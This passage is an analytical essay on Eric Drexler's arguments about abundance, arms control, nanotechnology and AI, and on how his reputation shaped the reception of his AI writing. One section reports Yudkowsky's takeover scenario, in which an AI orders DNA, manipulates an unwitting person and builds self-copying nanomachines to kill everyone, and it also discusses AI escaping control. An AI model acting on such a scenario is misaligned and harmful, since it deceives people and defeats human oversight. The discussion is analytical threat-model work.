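Uncertainty may also make a government more afraid of its rivals, so it doesn't always encourage restraint. Drexler's better argument is that if the uncertainty ends, a nuclear power that believes it is about to lose may strike while it can. It might, for example, explode a weapon high above the sea near its rival's coast, which could ruin the electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone. The rival would then be in danger even if it was right to believe it would win. This is a strong reason not to try to dominate a nuclear power, and it would be just as strong without the prospect of abundance.

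As a lasting solution, Drexler proposes "defensive stability", in which each side can protect itself without threatening the other. In 2019, the Washington think tank CNAS considered it an open question whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Drexler replies in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) that the question assumes both sides deploy weapons on a similar scale. If countries agree to build defences in enormous numbers and verify that nobody is building much else, the defences can win by quantity.

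In a footnote to the arms-race essay, Drexler predicts that secure software will come first, followed by reliable methods of verification, then greatly expanded production, and finally mass deployment of defences, which depends on the other three. This order is awkward for him because countries would be able to produce weapons on a vast scale for some time before they had the defences to stop them. Verification should at least be available by then, if governments have agreed to use it.

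### Promises that rivals can check

A promise to share future wealth is worth little if the stronger party can break it later. Drexler relies on "structured transparency", arrangements that reveal particular facts while protecting other secrets. For instance, an AI system might search a factory's records and report only whether the factory was making missiles. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also suggests that AI could monitor agreements reliably and impartially. Both sides would still have to trust the monitoring system. Drexler hopes that software with machine-checked proofs will help, and that governments can gradually build confidence, starting from imperfect equipment.

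*Coercive Cooperation* (2025) illustrates the stakes with a table of payoffs for two great powers. If both cooperate, each gains 95. If one seeks domination and the other cooperates, the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100. If both seek domination, each might gain 100 or lose 100. The small gap between 95 and 100 follows from the argument about abundance. Drexler admits that the table covers only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

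Drexler writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. They need that confidence because, on these numbers, each side does better by seeking domination whatever the other does. If the other side cooperates, it gets 100 instead of 95. If the other side also seeks domination, it gets an even gamble, worth zero on average, instead of a certain loss of 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each have reason to betray the other although both would do better if neither did.

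Inspection can change the result. Suppose inspectors catch one in ten attempts at domination, and both sides then return to an arms race worth zero. Cheating on a faithful partner is now worth 90, less than the 95 from cooperating. Because abundance has made the temptation to cheat so small, even weak inspection is enough to remove it. Fear is harder to remove, because if each side thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is cheating, inspectors would have to catch about one in four attempts to make cooperation the better choice.

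Drexler doesn't expect governments to reach this point by good will. He proposes that a country which sees the advantages of mutual defence should press a rival that doesn't towards an arrangement that benefits both, a policy he calls "coercive cooperation". He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction made by the strategist Thomas Schelling. A country that makes a threat promises a punishment that would also harm itself, whereas one that gives a warning describes what will follow anyway, in this case the dangers of an uncontrolled arms race.

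A rival may find the distinction hard to see. Drexler writes that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, this suggests hostile intent, and stepping up military preparations would be a natural response. But the rival may just doubt that the inspections will work, and it would then see a country arming itself while demanding an agreement. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a forum proposal that uses the same phrase, calls for states to declare in advance when they will intervene and how they will escalate, and those declarations look much more like Schelling's threats.

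Drexler suggests that governments prepare plans for a late "pivot" to verified defence, when growing danger makes leaders willing to consider it. He thinks asking them to stop racing now would be unrealistic. Unofficial talks between experts from rival countries could work out draft agreements beforehand, and arms manufacturers would have defensive systems to build. The proposal allows for political constraints, and preparing the plans takes few resources. Its weakness is that countries would have to start trusting each other when the stakes are highest, after years of arming against one another.

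Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States could start earlier by credibly committing to share the benefits of advanced AI and respect other countries' sovereignty, so that they feel less need to race. But in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a group of specialists concluded that traditional arms control is ill-suited to such AI. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, called AI's potential effects on arms control and the security of democracies "increasingly worrisome". Drexler's pivot is still a proposal, and the competition he hoped to redirect is well under way.

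### The change from nanofactories to AI

By 2018 Drexler was basing his argument on abundance from AI rather than from nanofactories. He told his London audience that AI would bring "fast, highly effective automation" and recommended discussing that instead of production at the limits of physics, which policymakers would dismiss as science fiction.

Drexler's later version of the argument, in *The Platform*, is that AI will increase what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complicated systems on a large scale. He expects AI to run robots and also to design specialised machines that are faster and cheaper than robots. His example is an existing assembly machine that makes more than 300 million copies of one product a year, about ten a second, and can do nothing else. The nanofactory's devices were also fast and limited to one task.

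In 2013 Drexler and Pamlin argued that better production would reduce the gains from conflict, that rapid change would make the outcome of conflict harder to predict, and that countries should therefore develop the technology openly and together. The essays of 2024 and 2025 apply the same argument to AI, with more on how rivals could check on each other.

The first step is easier to believe when the abundance comes from AI rather than nanofactories. People can already see AI systems designing things and writing software, and other researchers have independently estimated what automated production could do. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* cites Damon Binder's finding that a simple solar power system, built by an economy with abundant robot labour, could double in size in a matter of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks and nothing slowed it, it would grow a thousandfold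 in about nine months. That is far slower than a nanofactory could grow in theory, but well within a government's planning horizon, as Drexler's argument requires.

The change also weakened the argument about raw materials. APM was supposed to end competition for scarce metals by building nearly everything from common elements, atom by atom, and Drexler and Pamlin explained use by use how this would work. Robots and ordinary factories still need copper and rare earths, and very fast growth would increase demand for them. Drexler says in his 2024 strategy essay that limits on energy and materials will relax dramatically, but he gives no comparable explanation of how that would happen without APM.

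## What became of nanotechnology in his AI writing

Drexler had not given up on nanofactories when he began to base his arguments on AI instead. In his 2018 London talk, he said that powerful AI would enormously expand productive capacity, partly through high-quality automation but "more realistically" through "physics-limited production technology", by which he meant production close to the best that the laws of physics allow. He added that this lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people are willing to discuss seriously.

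He had opened the talk with a similar remark, saying that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that now it was the other way around. This fits his own career fairly well, since he spoke to a Senate subcommittee about molecular machines in 1992 and by 2018 was speaking about superintelligence at OpenAI and DeepMind. But he exaggerated, because he had given an overview of atomically precise manufacturing (APM) at a conference in Bristol only the year before. He also told the London audience about starships for billionaires, so he evidently felt free to discuss what APM might make, but not how it would work.

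Drexler was just as reticent in the 2019 report. He never uses the word "nanotechnology" in the first 37 of its 40 sections. He comes closest in the section on medical research, where he says in brackets that "molecular systems engineering" might radically improve physical tools, but that this would not change his argument. Elsewhere, without mentioning nanofactories, he lists spacecraft design and chemical synthesis among the tasks a general learner might master, and imagines civilisation devoting "literally astronomical" resources to its security.

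He does not explain the omission, but there is a good reason for it. His account of how AI develops does not depend on whether anyone can build a nanofactory, so discussing one would only have given sceptical readers something else to doubt.

### The changes of name

When Drexler did write about his first subject, he kept renaming it.

| Name | When he used it | Reason, stated or likely |
|---|---|---|
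| Nanotechnology, or molecular nanotechnology | From the 1980s | To separate building with individual molecules from handling matter in bulk |
| Molecular manufacturing | By the early 2000s | Funding agencies were using "nanotechnology" for nearly all nanoscale research |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | From the 2010s | Probably to describe the product exactly and drop the prefix "nano" |
| Physics-limited production technology | 2018 | Probably to describe the result without the machinery |
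| Generative nanotechnology | 2024 | To separate technology that makes things from inert nanomaterials |

The change to APM also reflected his move from assemblers to nanofactories. Open Philanthropy noted that he had explained assemblers in less technical detail than nanofactories. It did not count carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (DNA folded into chosen shapes) or scanning tunnelling microscopes as APM, because none of them allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see.

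The older term "nanotechnology" still means different things to different people. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, it makes many materials scientists think of nanotubes and chip factories, and some science fiction fans think of robots that devour everything. The word was never very helpful, since it only gives a size.

"Generative nanotechnology" is therefore a surprising name, because Drexler had spent a decade avoiding the word "nanotechnology". He explained that the word had become much less interesting once people "hijacked" it to fund research on nanomaterials. Adding "generative" restores the idea of making things. It also recalls generative AI, perhaps deliberately, because he introduced the term in an essay about what generative AI had done for protein design.

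### The protein route of 1981

In that essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), Drexler returned to a paper he published in 1981. He predicted in it that people would learn to design protein molecules, and that this would open a path to molecular machinery able to position reactive groups of atoms precisely. He complained that most people forgot this was the plan.

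Proteins are an attractive place to start because cells already make them to order. A laboratory can write an amino-acid sequence as DNA, put the DNA into bacteria, and let their ribosomes build the chain. The chain then folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Choosing the sequence is difficult. There are 20 common amino acids, so a short chain of 100 has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences, and most don't fold into anything useful.

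For about forty years protein design was possible but, as Drexler says, remarkably difficult. Deep learning made it much easier, and Drexler writes that the old obstacle has "melted away". A diffusion model, a kind of program also used to generate pictures, starts from random positions and removes the randomness in small steps until it has a plausible protein shape. Another program proposes sequences that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor such as DeepMind's AlphaFold then checks the proposals before anyone makes the molecule.

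He is largely right about protein design. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold. Anna Lauko, Samuel Pellock and colleagues went further in "Computational design of serine hydrolases" (2025), using a diffusion model to design new enzymes that break chemical bonds in several steps, starting from little more than a description of the few atoms that catalyse the reaction. When they determined the structures of some of these enzymes, the protein backbones matched the designs to within about a tenth of a nanometre, which is the precision Drexler's essay gives as necessary for APM.

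People can now design a protein that holds reactive groups in chosen positions, a good part of what Drexler predicted in 1981. But each enzyme designed this way carries out one kind of reaction, while the self-assembling 3D printer he proposed as a first device would have to work on one site after another under programmed control. In 2022 Baker's laboratory published designs for protein axles and rotors that fit together and can settle in several relative positions, but nothing makes them turn in a chosen direction. Nobody appears to have built a protein machine that puts small molecules at programmed places on a workpiece.

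Protein engineering also faced obstacles other than design. Many proteins fall apart when they get hot or dry, and they can be expensive to make and purify. Natural enzymes called hydrogenases produce hydrogen using cheap metals such as iron and nickel, yet industry builds electrolysers that use iridium, one of the rarest metals on Earth. If protein engineering mainly lacked better design, engineered enzymes should begin to replace such equipment. That would be a useful test of Drexler's claim well before anyone builds a nanofactory.

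He acknowledges that the path is still long, running from systems of proteins through several further generations of materials and devices. He expects that design "will again be the bottleneck", with AI setting the pace. This is difficult to reconcile with his earlier view that the hard, dry machines of the later stages would be simple to design. If that earlier view is right, AI design helps most at the beginning of the path. Near the end, the difficulty is making the parts, and a better design program can't help much until somebody has the tools to build what it designs.

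### Why he told readers to set it aside

Drexler still expects a great deal from mature nanotechnology. He writes that nanoscale machinery could work on individual cells, make spacecraft at least ten times cheaper or lighter, and help return the atmosphere to normal within about a decade.

Much of this depends on a simple scaling rule. If an arm of length *L* moves at speed *v*, it completes roughly

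*v ÷ L cycles per second*

An arm one metre long that moves at 10 centimetres a second takes ten seconds to complete a cycle. An arm 100 nanometres long moving at the same speed completes a million cycles a second. Both arms handle pieces in proportion to their size, so the small one processes its own weight in material ten million times faster. This is why Drexler thinks a nanofactory could be highly productive, provided that the small machines work and don't overheat.

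Yet he begins the essay by telling readers they can largely set these prospects aside for present purposes, because robotics, greater production capacity and automated research point in the same direction and have similar consequences. He calls the article an important "heads-up", not a key argument. Near the end he writes that AI is pivotal and "physical technologies are secondary".

Arguing without relying on nanotechnology makes sense as a way to persuade people. A government official who doubts nanofactories may still accept that AI will make factories far more productive, and Drexler's argument about abundance and cooperation requires only that. It makes less sense for military planning. In 2013, he and Dennis Pamlin warned that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could drastically change weapons. Officials who plan only for better robots would be badly prepared for that change, so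 whether they can ignore nanotechnology depends on how soon it arrives after advanced AI.

Drexler ends by saying that "fantasies" about tiny fingers that handle single atoms had started a "pointless, toxic controversy", and he asks, "Let's not go there again." He doesn't name Smalley. His request goes slightly too far, because although the argument about fingers isn't worth reviving, designing proteins doesn't answer Smalley's better question about how many reactions would work reliably.

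### MSEP.one

The same year, Drexler launched MSEP.one, free, open-source software for designing molecular machines. MSEP stands for Molecular Systems Engineering Platform, which uses the phrase he had used in the 2019 report. People with professional game design experience wrote the program. Users can build components such as gears and bearings from atoms and simulate how they move.

Drexler hoped that volunteers would create a large library of parts, eventually enough to design a whole factory. Critics would then have to argue with expert chemists about how well a particular design would work, rather than just call the idea impossible. He also hoped to make the software enjoyable enough to use for fun. One early user, who tried it for less than an hour, found it easier and more professional than equivalent programs from twenty years before, but said it still felt like work.

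A more serious doubt is that, at its launch, MSEP.one supported stiff, diamond-like machinery but not proteins or DNA, so it could not help with the route that Drexler said AI had just reopened. Users of the prediction site Manifold gave a 51 per cent chance that the first such technology would come through proteins, and gave no other route more than 13 per cent.

Drexler had reason to begin with diamond-like parts, which are rigid and regular enough for an amateur to understand and model. Proteins are more complicated, and predicting how two of them fit together takes sophisticated software. But *Nanosystems* had already shown in 1992 that diamond-like parts look good in calculations. Readers who found that book unconvincing mostly wanted to know how anyone would make the parts, and a larger library of designs wouldn't show them how.

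Drexler's wider purpose was to prevent surprise, because he worries that world leaders won't realise how powerful nanotechnology could be until AI suddenly makes it available. Some people who share his technical views and this worry would rather delay nanotechnology until the most turbulent period of AI development is over, because it could help a country with a lead in AI to conquer the others, or help an AI to escape human control. Others reply that greater industrial capacity would also strengthen humanity's defences, for example by making it cheap to install detectors for new diseases everywhere. Software that nobody can yet use to build anything probably makes little difference either way.

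### Nanotechnology in arguments about AI takeover

Other writers on AI have written much more openly about Drexler's machines. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. People often ask him how a program without a body could do this. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he answers with a scenario involving nanotechnology.

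In Yudkowsky's story, an AI with internet access works out which proteins it needs and emails the DNA sequences to companies that make such molecules to order. It pays or persuades someone who has no idea what is going on to mix the products in a beaker. The proteins assemble into a simple nanofactory, which builds tougher machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world, and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this as a minimum, since a superintelligence might find something better. He chose nanotechnology because researchers had already calculated in detail what should be physically possible, and *Nanosystems* is the main source of those calculations.

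The first half of the story closely follows Drexler's protein route. Yudkowsky recalls that critics once doubted even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and says he has heard this doubt less since AlphaFold.

The second half is much closer to *Engines of Creation*. The machines that spread through the air are free-living and copy themselves, like those in the gray goo scenario, while a nanofactory's devices are fixed in place. Drexler had long since turned away from such free-living machines and thought nobody would make them by accident. That is reassuring about human engineers, who have little reason to make them on purpose, but a hostile AI might have a reason to do so.

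Chemists who doubted Drexler's machines have the same reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's, starting with the lack of a route from proteins to diamond-like material. There may also be too few kinds of atom, with too few sizes and ways of bonding, to make all the parts such a machine needs. Or the machine might break down too often. One researcher sympathetic to the idea, who had a relevant doctorate and had worked on the question for about nine months, guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance that complex APM is possible at all, and only a 5 to 25 per cent chance that it could make a wide range of excellent products cheaply and quickly.

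Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that his argument requires much less of nanotechnology than Drexler's does, because a weapon doesn't have to make a wide range of products or run cheaply for years. And if diamond-like machines turn out to be impossible, a superintelligence could use engineered diseases or fleets of ordinary robots instead. This is a fair defence of his conclusion, but it makes *Nanosystems* an illustration rather than a necessary step in the argument.

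The disagreement about speed is harder to resolve. Yudkowsky's AI gets its proteins right with very few experiments. Suppose that going from the first protein to the finished machine takes 200 rounds of experiments, that each round depends on the last, and that growing and testing the molecules takes two weeks. The work will then take nearly eight years, however fast the AI thinks. If better predictions cut the number of rounds to 20, it will take nine months. Running many experiments at once makes each round more informative but doesn't make it shorter. (These numbers are only for illustration, because nobody knows how many rounds it would take.)

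In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated what finished machines could do, not how many failures would come before them. Robin Hanson had criticized the same omission in 2013, with human engineers in mind. The book doesn't attempt to prove that an AI could build nanomachines within weeks, so citing it isn't enough to establish that claim.

In July 2026, Epoch AI quoted the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI found it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But it complained that people had thought hard about how capable AI might become but had barely considered how difficult particular inventions would be.

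It proposed a remedy close to Drexler's old method. Researchers should choose a technology and define it exactly, state how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. For instance, they could assume a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. If they probably couldn't, people would at least know which further abilities were in dispute.

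Epoch AI defends this kind of work with two successes. Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets came 41 years before a rocket reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. The National Research Council had also compared Tsiolkovsky's work with Drexler's. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they support its case. The only public example it could find of anyone combining such engineering with explicit assumptions about AI was Damon Binder's study of solar power. So, as of mid-2026, people were still arguing about AI and nanotechnology without a published estimate that either side could check.

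An AI trying to survive would also depend on people to run power stations and repair computers, so killing everyone too early would soon shut it down. A working nanofactory would remove this dependence much sooner than ordinary robots could. People who fear a takeover therefore have reason to be wary of even a limited nanofactory, because an AI might use it to build a less limited one.

Drexler himself doubts that a takeover would be so easy. He told the London audience that anyone who wants to seize the world has to overthrow the Chinese government, probably at the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI China has. He said that an intelligent system asked for a plan would advise against trying.

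In the 2019 report, Drexler gives a fuller answer. He argues that an AI can overpower everyone else only if nobody else has comparable abilities, and he expects people to have superintelligent services before anyone builds a dangerous agent. They could use these services to prepare. AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defences in simulations whose physics favoured attackers more than real physics does. People would then build defences with large margins of safety and monitor what dangerous equipment others could assemble. He admits that this raises more questions than it answers.

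The plan also depends on anticipating the attacks. Drexler wrote that the designers would need a good approximation to everything technology could ever do, at least on paper. That would have to include self-copying molecular machines, so somebody would need to study in detail the weapons he left out of the report.

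## How his reputation affected the reception of his AI work

Drexler left nanotechnology out of nearly all of his 2019 report, and most of its first reviewers didn't bring it up either. They argued about services and agents, and some complained about the report's length. The clearest case of a reader doubting his AI writing because of his old forecasts came about seven years later, in an online discussion of how to read him.

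Drexler's reputation from nanotechnology could have gotten him meetings and a sympathetic hearing, or made people doubt whatever he wrote next. The benefits are easier to document, because people who meet or praise someone tend to leave a record, while those who stop reading when they see his name usually leave none.

### The first readers of the report

Drexler's AI ideas were circulating before FHI published them. The 2017 *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* approved of the way he questioned key assumptions and found some merit in his ideas, but said people should be much more uncertain about AI than his texts often implied.

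Reviews of Drexler's finished report began to appear within days. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, summarized it because he considered its 210 pages "gargantuan". He focused on the earlier chapters, which he thought mattered most for understanding the model, and later added a link to updates after more discussion with Drexler.

Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* before reading Shah's summary. He called the ideas important and well worth engaging with, but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. He was the only early reviewer who clearly brought up nanotechnology, comparing Drexler's preference for AI services with Drexler's earlier preference for nanofactories. Ngo's objections to the model had nothing to do with whether nanofactories would work.

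That year, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind included the services model among the safety frameworks they drew as diagrams. Researchers at a leading laboratory therefore took it seriously enough to analyse it, although one paper is not much evidence that it influenced what the laboratory built.

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed the report in *Book Review*. He introduced Drexler as a researcher who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford, and never mentioned nanotechnology. The report's main idea now seemed like common sense to him, and it worried him that he hadn't thought of any of it when he read *Superintelligence* in 2014. When they met a few years before the review, Drexler had told him that his work was getting a mixed reception.

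The reviewers didn't mention nanotechnology, but this is only weak evidence that they didn't care about it, because a reviewer who kept to the report's contents had little reason to bring it up. Still, a reviewer who distrusted Drexler because of his nanotechnology work would probably have warned readers about it, and Alexander evidently felt no need to.

Alexander also asked his readers whether anyone had made the argument before. Many pointed to Robin Hanson, who had predicted multiple AI systems rather than one, or to earlier debates about AI as a tool. One commenter, Said Achmiz, cited posts going back to 2012. Another, Dave Orr, wrote that he had been making the same point in discussions at Google, but not publicly.

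Orr's comment makes it harder to trace Drexler's influence. If people inside AI companies reached similar conclusions on their own, a company that builds its products as services may not have got the idea from him. The comment also suggests a reason for the muted response unrelated to his reputation: some readers thought they had heard the argument before.

### Help from his earlier work

Drexler's work on nanotechnology brought him to the attention of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. The funder decided to investigate atomically precise manufacturing (APM) because some surveys of global catastrophic risks listed APM and governments and philanthropists seemed to be ignoring it. Its staff interviewed five people, including Drexler, and also talked to him informally and read documents he gave them. They consulted him as an authority on a possible catastrophe, which is why he talked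 to Dario Amodei about molecular machinery in January 2015.

The contact continued after he started writing about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab* (2016) records a conversation with Marblestone and Drexler about a recent workshop on molecular 3D printing, what it would take to build a self-assembling printer, and how to fund such work. These contacts show that people at Open Philanthropy were willing to listen to him, but not that anyone there took his AI work more seriously as a result.

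His reputation probably helped him more through Oxford. He gave his first lecture there on APM, and the university then gave him a place among people working on AI. When Alexander reviewed the report, Drexler's post at FHI was enough to introduce him. An engineer without such a post would have found it much harder to get the same 210 pages read. This is an inference, since nobody has said they read the report because of where he worked.

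Many people who worried about AI already admired his nanotechnology books. One of them, who had researched a history of existential risk, considered Drexler's contribution the most original in that history, with little before it except Feynman's 1959 talk. Another gave little weight to Smalley's authority because Smalley had reportedly endorsed a book attacking evolution. This reader thought that if Smalley underestimated what evolution could build, he may also have underestimated what engineers could build.

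Some of these admirers also believe that materials scientists ruined Drexler's field to win its grants. One popular version wrongly dates $500 million of funding under President Clinton to 1990, before he took office. People who think the scientific establishment treated Drexler unfairly have a reason to listen to him on AI, even if their history is wrong. But people who comment on such discussions are often enthusiasts, so their comments don't show how common this view is.

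Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treated Drexler's nanotechnology work as a credential. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Clark (2026) called Drexler "one of the godfathers of nanotechnology" and credited him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet truly powerful AI as a collection of improving services rather than an inscrutable independent agent. Clark also found much of Drexler's later argument about building institutions for AI sensible.

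Clark's praise is good evidence that at least one senior person at a leading laboratory was not put off by the old controversy. He may not have had it in mind. In the same issue he wrote that AI runs on hardware made by "atomically-precise manufacturing processes", which would describe a nanofactory's products but doesn't describe today's chips. In any case, he had a more direct reason to recommend Drexler, since he thought an important part of the AI forecast had come true.

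### The failed forecasts

The strongest attack on Drexler's credibility followed the publication of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had read Drexler's writing on AI for more than a decade. Cotton-Barratt published it because people he recommended Drexler's writing to often didn't know what to do with it. The guide doesn't mention nanotechnology, but a reader soon raised the subject.

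This reader cited an evaluation of thirty-year predictions that seven futurists had made in 1995, in which Drexler came last. According to the reader, Drexler had expected that by 2026 complete molecular assemblers and uploaded minds would exist, a substantial part of the economy would be outside the solar system, and doctors would be able to revive people frozen after death. The reader asked why, given that record, anyone should be interested in what he predicts today.

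Another participant replied that Drexler had predicted in *Engines of Creation* that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade, when hardly anyone else imagined it. (The World Wide Web became public in 1991, five years after the book.) The participant added that Drexler had since almost entirely stopped predicting when technologies would arrive, so people should read him to learn what might be possible.

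Cotton-Barratt agreed that Drexler had never seemed especially good at predicting dates, and said he wasn't asking anyone to defer to Drexler. But he thought Drexler was good at reasoning about the shape of future technology. If everything on the 1995 list happened within the next thirty years, Drexler's timing would have been off by a factor of two, which Cotton-Barratt would mostly count as a success. The critic was confident that no more than one of the items would happen by then.

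The critic also had a better answer: Drexler's arguments about the future had themselves been "highly persuasive and yet turned out to be badly wrong". Hundreds of other people were writing about AI, many with more expertise and no such record.

Drexler's dates were clearly wrong. A collection of old predictions at Elon University includes another of his, from *Wired* in 1993, that devices would shrink to molecular size around 2015, so that a million of that year's supercomputers could fit in a pocket. In 2015 transistors were still tens of nanometres long, and a good phone could in theory do arithmetic about as fast as one of the top supercomputers of 1993, so his prediction was too optimistic by a factor of roughly a million.

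The 1995 list is a little less damning than it looks, because its four items are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. In *Engines*, Drexler expected assemblers to make the other advances possible, including machines small enough to repair frozen cells. When assemblers didn't arrive, the other advances had little chance of arriving on time either.

But this also shows how Drexler's method can fail. He works out what would follow from one advance, then what would follow from that, so an error near the start undermines every later conclusion. His plan for defensive stability has the same structure, because its last step depends on three earlier ones. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving in time, the chance of all three doing so would be only about 50 per cent.

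The critic's objection is therefore stronger against Drexler's strategy essays than against his 2019 report. In the report, he argued mainly from how people were already building AI and gave no dates. Readers have also had several years to compare the report with what happened, so they can judge its description of AI development without asking how well he forecast nanotechnology.

Drexler has a principled reason for no longer giving dates. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that "predictions and odds are for spectators", while participants weigh options. He assumes that something has gone well and works backwards to find what it would have required. This helps participants discover options, but they also need odds, because a government can't prepare for everything and has to choose which plans to fund. They need rough dates too, because advice about AI could be useless if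 its timing is wrong by even five years, though a thirty-year error may be forgivable in the history of manufacturing.

### Why the forecasts failed

Anyone deciding how far to trust Drexler on AI also needs to know why he was wrong about nanotechnology. One sympathetic review of his 1986 forecast blames institutions more than physics. The reviewer says Drexler assumed that at least one government could still carry out projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The reviewer thinks that from about 1940 to 1969 the United States had an unusual ability to put very talented people in charge of enormous resources, and then lost it.

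In this account, private investors wouldn't fill the gap. They would have to wait ten or twenty years for a return, and much of the profit might go to others, because the first assemblers would mostly help people build better ones.

Several readers of the review thought Drexler had underestimated how hard the science was. One, who had done a doctorate using scanning tunnelling microscopes, said that gas contaminates even a very clean surface and that atoms stick in unwanted places. This reader compared building with single atoms to asking a robot made of jelly to shuffle cards without sensors. Another replied that these were engineering problems and that no physical law ruled out a solution.

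The two explanations have different implications for his work on AI. Misjudging how atoms behave would be little evidence of whether Drexler understands AI, but misjudging what governments can do would bear directly on his AI strategy, which depends on rival governments inspecting each other and mass-producing defences. The political explanation is kinder to his nanotechnology forecast but more worrying for his recent essays. His plan for a late pivot to defence allows for slow and quarrelsome politics, but governments would still have to carry out an enormous programme once the crisis came.

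The critic complained that the failed predictions didn't seem to have reduced Drexler's authority in these circles. The people most likely to read his AI work apparently either didn't know about the forecasts or had decided to overlook them.

### Outside AI safety

People outside AI safety are more likely to know Drexler for nanotechnology, and writers on AI sometimes mention him as part of its history. *Techno-pipe dreams* describes Bill Joy's fears at the end of the twentieth century, when nanotechnology seemed a more pressing threat than AI, which "didn't seem to be getting very far". It mentions Drexler as the author of the book that alarmed Joy. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* gives him a similar role, crediting him with reviving and greatly expanding Feynman's vision.

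Such comparisons could make it awkward for Drexler to advise people on AI. Readers who remember gray goo as a scare that came to nothing see him as an example of failed technological prediction, and his warnings about AI may sound familiar to them. Nobody has measured how many readers react this way.

Some people also confuse his views with those of other writers. In one online discussion, a commenter dismissed both Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky for greatly overestimating molecular nanotechnology. In another, someone explained that Drexler's position on AI was more moderate than Yudkowsky's, and that much of the 2019 report argues against the usual case for an AI takeover. Drexler's past may hurt him here, because readers who know that both men took nanofactories seriously may assume that they also agree about AI and never learn otherwise.

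Drexler evidently believes that the old dispute still affects how people see him. In the footnotes to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes APM as a prospect "outside current credibility" and refers to the "frozen residue of controversy" still found online. He attributes this residue, where it concerns basic principles, to misunderstandings, and says that the 2006 National Academies committee endorsed the soundness of the physical principles.

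The footnote is more favourable to Drexler than the committee was, since the committee would not vouch for the performance he had calculated. A sceptic who checks the source may trust him less, though the essay's argument about AI doesn't depend on the footnote.

The controversy has not shut him out of policy work, since RAND Europe made him a senior research fellow. But it is hard to find any public response to his AI writing from the chemists and physicists who argued with him about nanotechnology, or from officials who remember the dispute. They are the people most likely to carry doubts over from nanotechnology to his AI work, but it is unclear how much they have, since they may have read it and had nothing to say, or never heard of it.

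### The difficulty of reading him

Drexler's AI work would have been hard to promote even if he had never written about nanotechnology. Alexander found the 2019 report less readable than *Superintelligence* and wrote that, despite its highly structured outline, its claims "start sounding the same after a while".

Alexander also got one of Drexler's main claims wrong. He wrote in his review that automating every part of AI research would be a weird project that nobody would choose first, and that human researchers would still have to apply the results. Drexler had argued nearly the reverse, that developers would automate the whole process one job at a time. Alexander admitted that he didn't understand why Drexler expected little pressure to build agents. He was an interested reader who had talked to Drexler, so less patient readers probably missed these points too.

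Drexler probably limited the work's readership by issuing it as a technical report from FHI rather than through a machine-learning journal or conference, where researchers outside AI safety might have come across it. After language models arrived, many of his examples of separate specialised systems soon looked dated.

Cotton-Barratt, who admires the work, begins his guide by warning that Drexler's writing is abstract and dense, and that Drexler often challenges readers' basic concepts without saying so and avoids some questions. He advises reading at least one whole article before worrying about the details, because part of the argument may make no sense without the rest. He then recommends returning to particular paragraphs and testing them against concrete examples, perhaps with suggestions from a language model.

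Cotton-Barratt used to hope that other people could rewrite Drexler's ideas for different audiences, but he has largely given up on this. He now thinks readers need to work out versions of the ideas for themselves, much as a student masters a proof by learning to derive it. He has done this in several articles, including "Decomposing Agency", so Drexler has had some influence through people who rebuilt his arguments under their own names.

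Some readers who made the effort to read Drexler on AI were very impressed. A commenter on the Substack version of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* wrote that Drexler "got it as close to right as anyone so far". Another admirer recommended his work to someone trying to control AI by splitting up its tasks, and said that one of his essays had changed their view of AI risk more than anything since ChatGPT.

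Drexler hopes to reach governments in a similar way. In his account, an analyst understands and applies the framework, an adviser notices and looks up the source, and eventually a decision-maker asks better questions. But each person has to pass the ideas on in a shorter form. Cotton-Barratt's experience suggests that this often fails, and a busy minister is unlikely to rederive Drexler's arguments.

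#### Questions he left open

Cotton-Barratt also lists important subjects that Drexler says little about, including when people would still want agents, how far a few companies will dominate if only they can afford the largest models, and how the world he describes could go badly wrong. Drexler touches on several of these, but Cotton-Barratt thinks readers will struggle to learn much from what he says.

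One commenter, who had taken part in the original debate over AI services, said that Drexler failed to address such questions and ignored them when other people asked, which the commenter found "totally inexplicable". Cotton-Barratt suggested, without claiming it was true, that Drexler may think other people are better placed to answer these questions and may find them a distraction from his main message.

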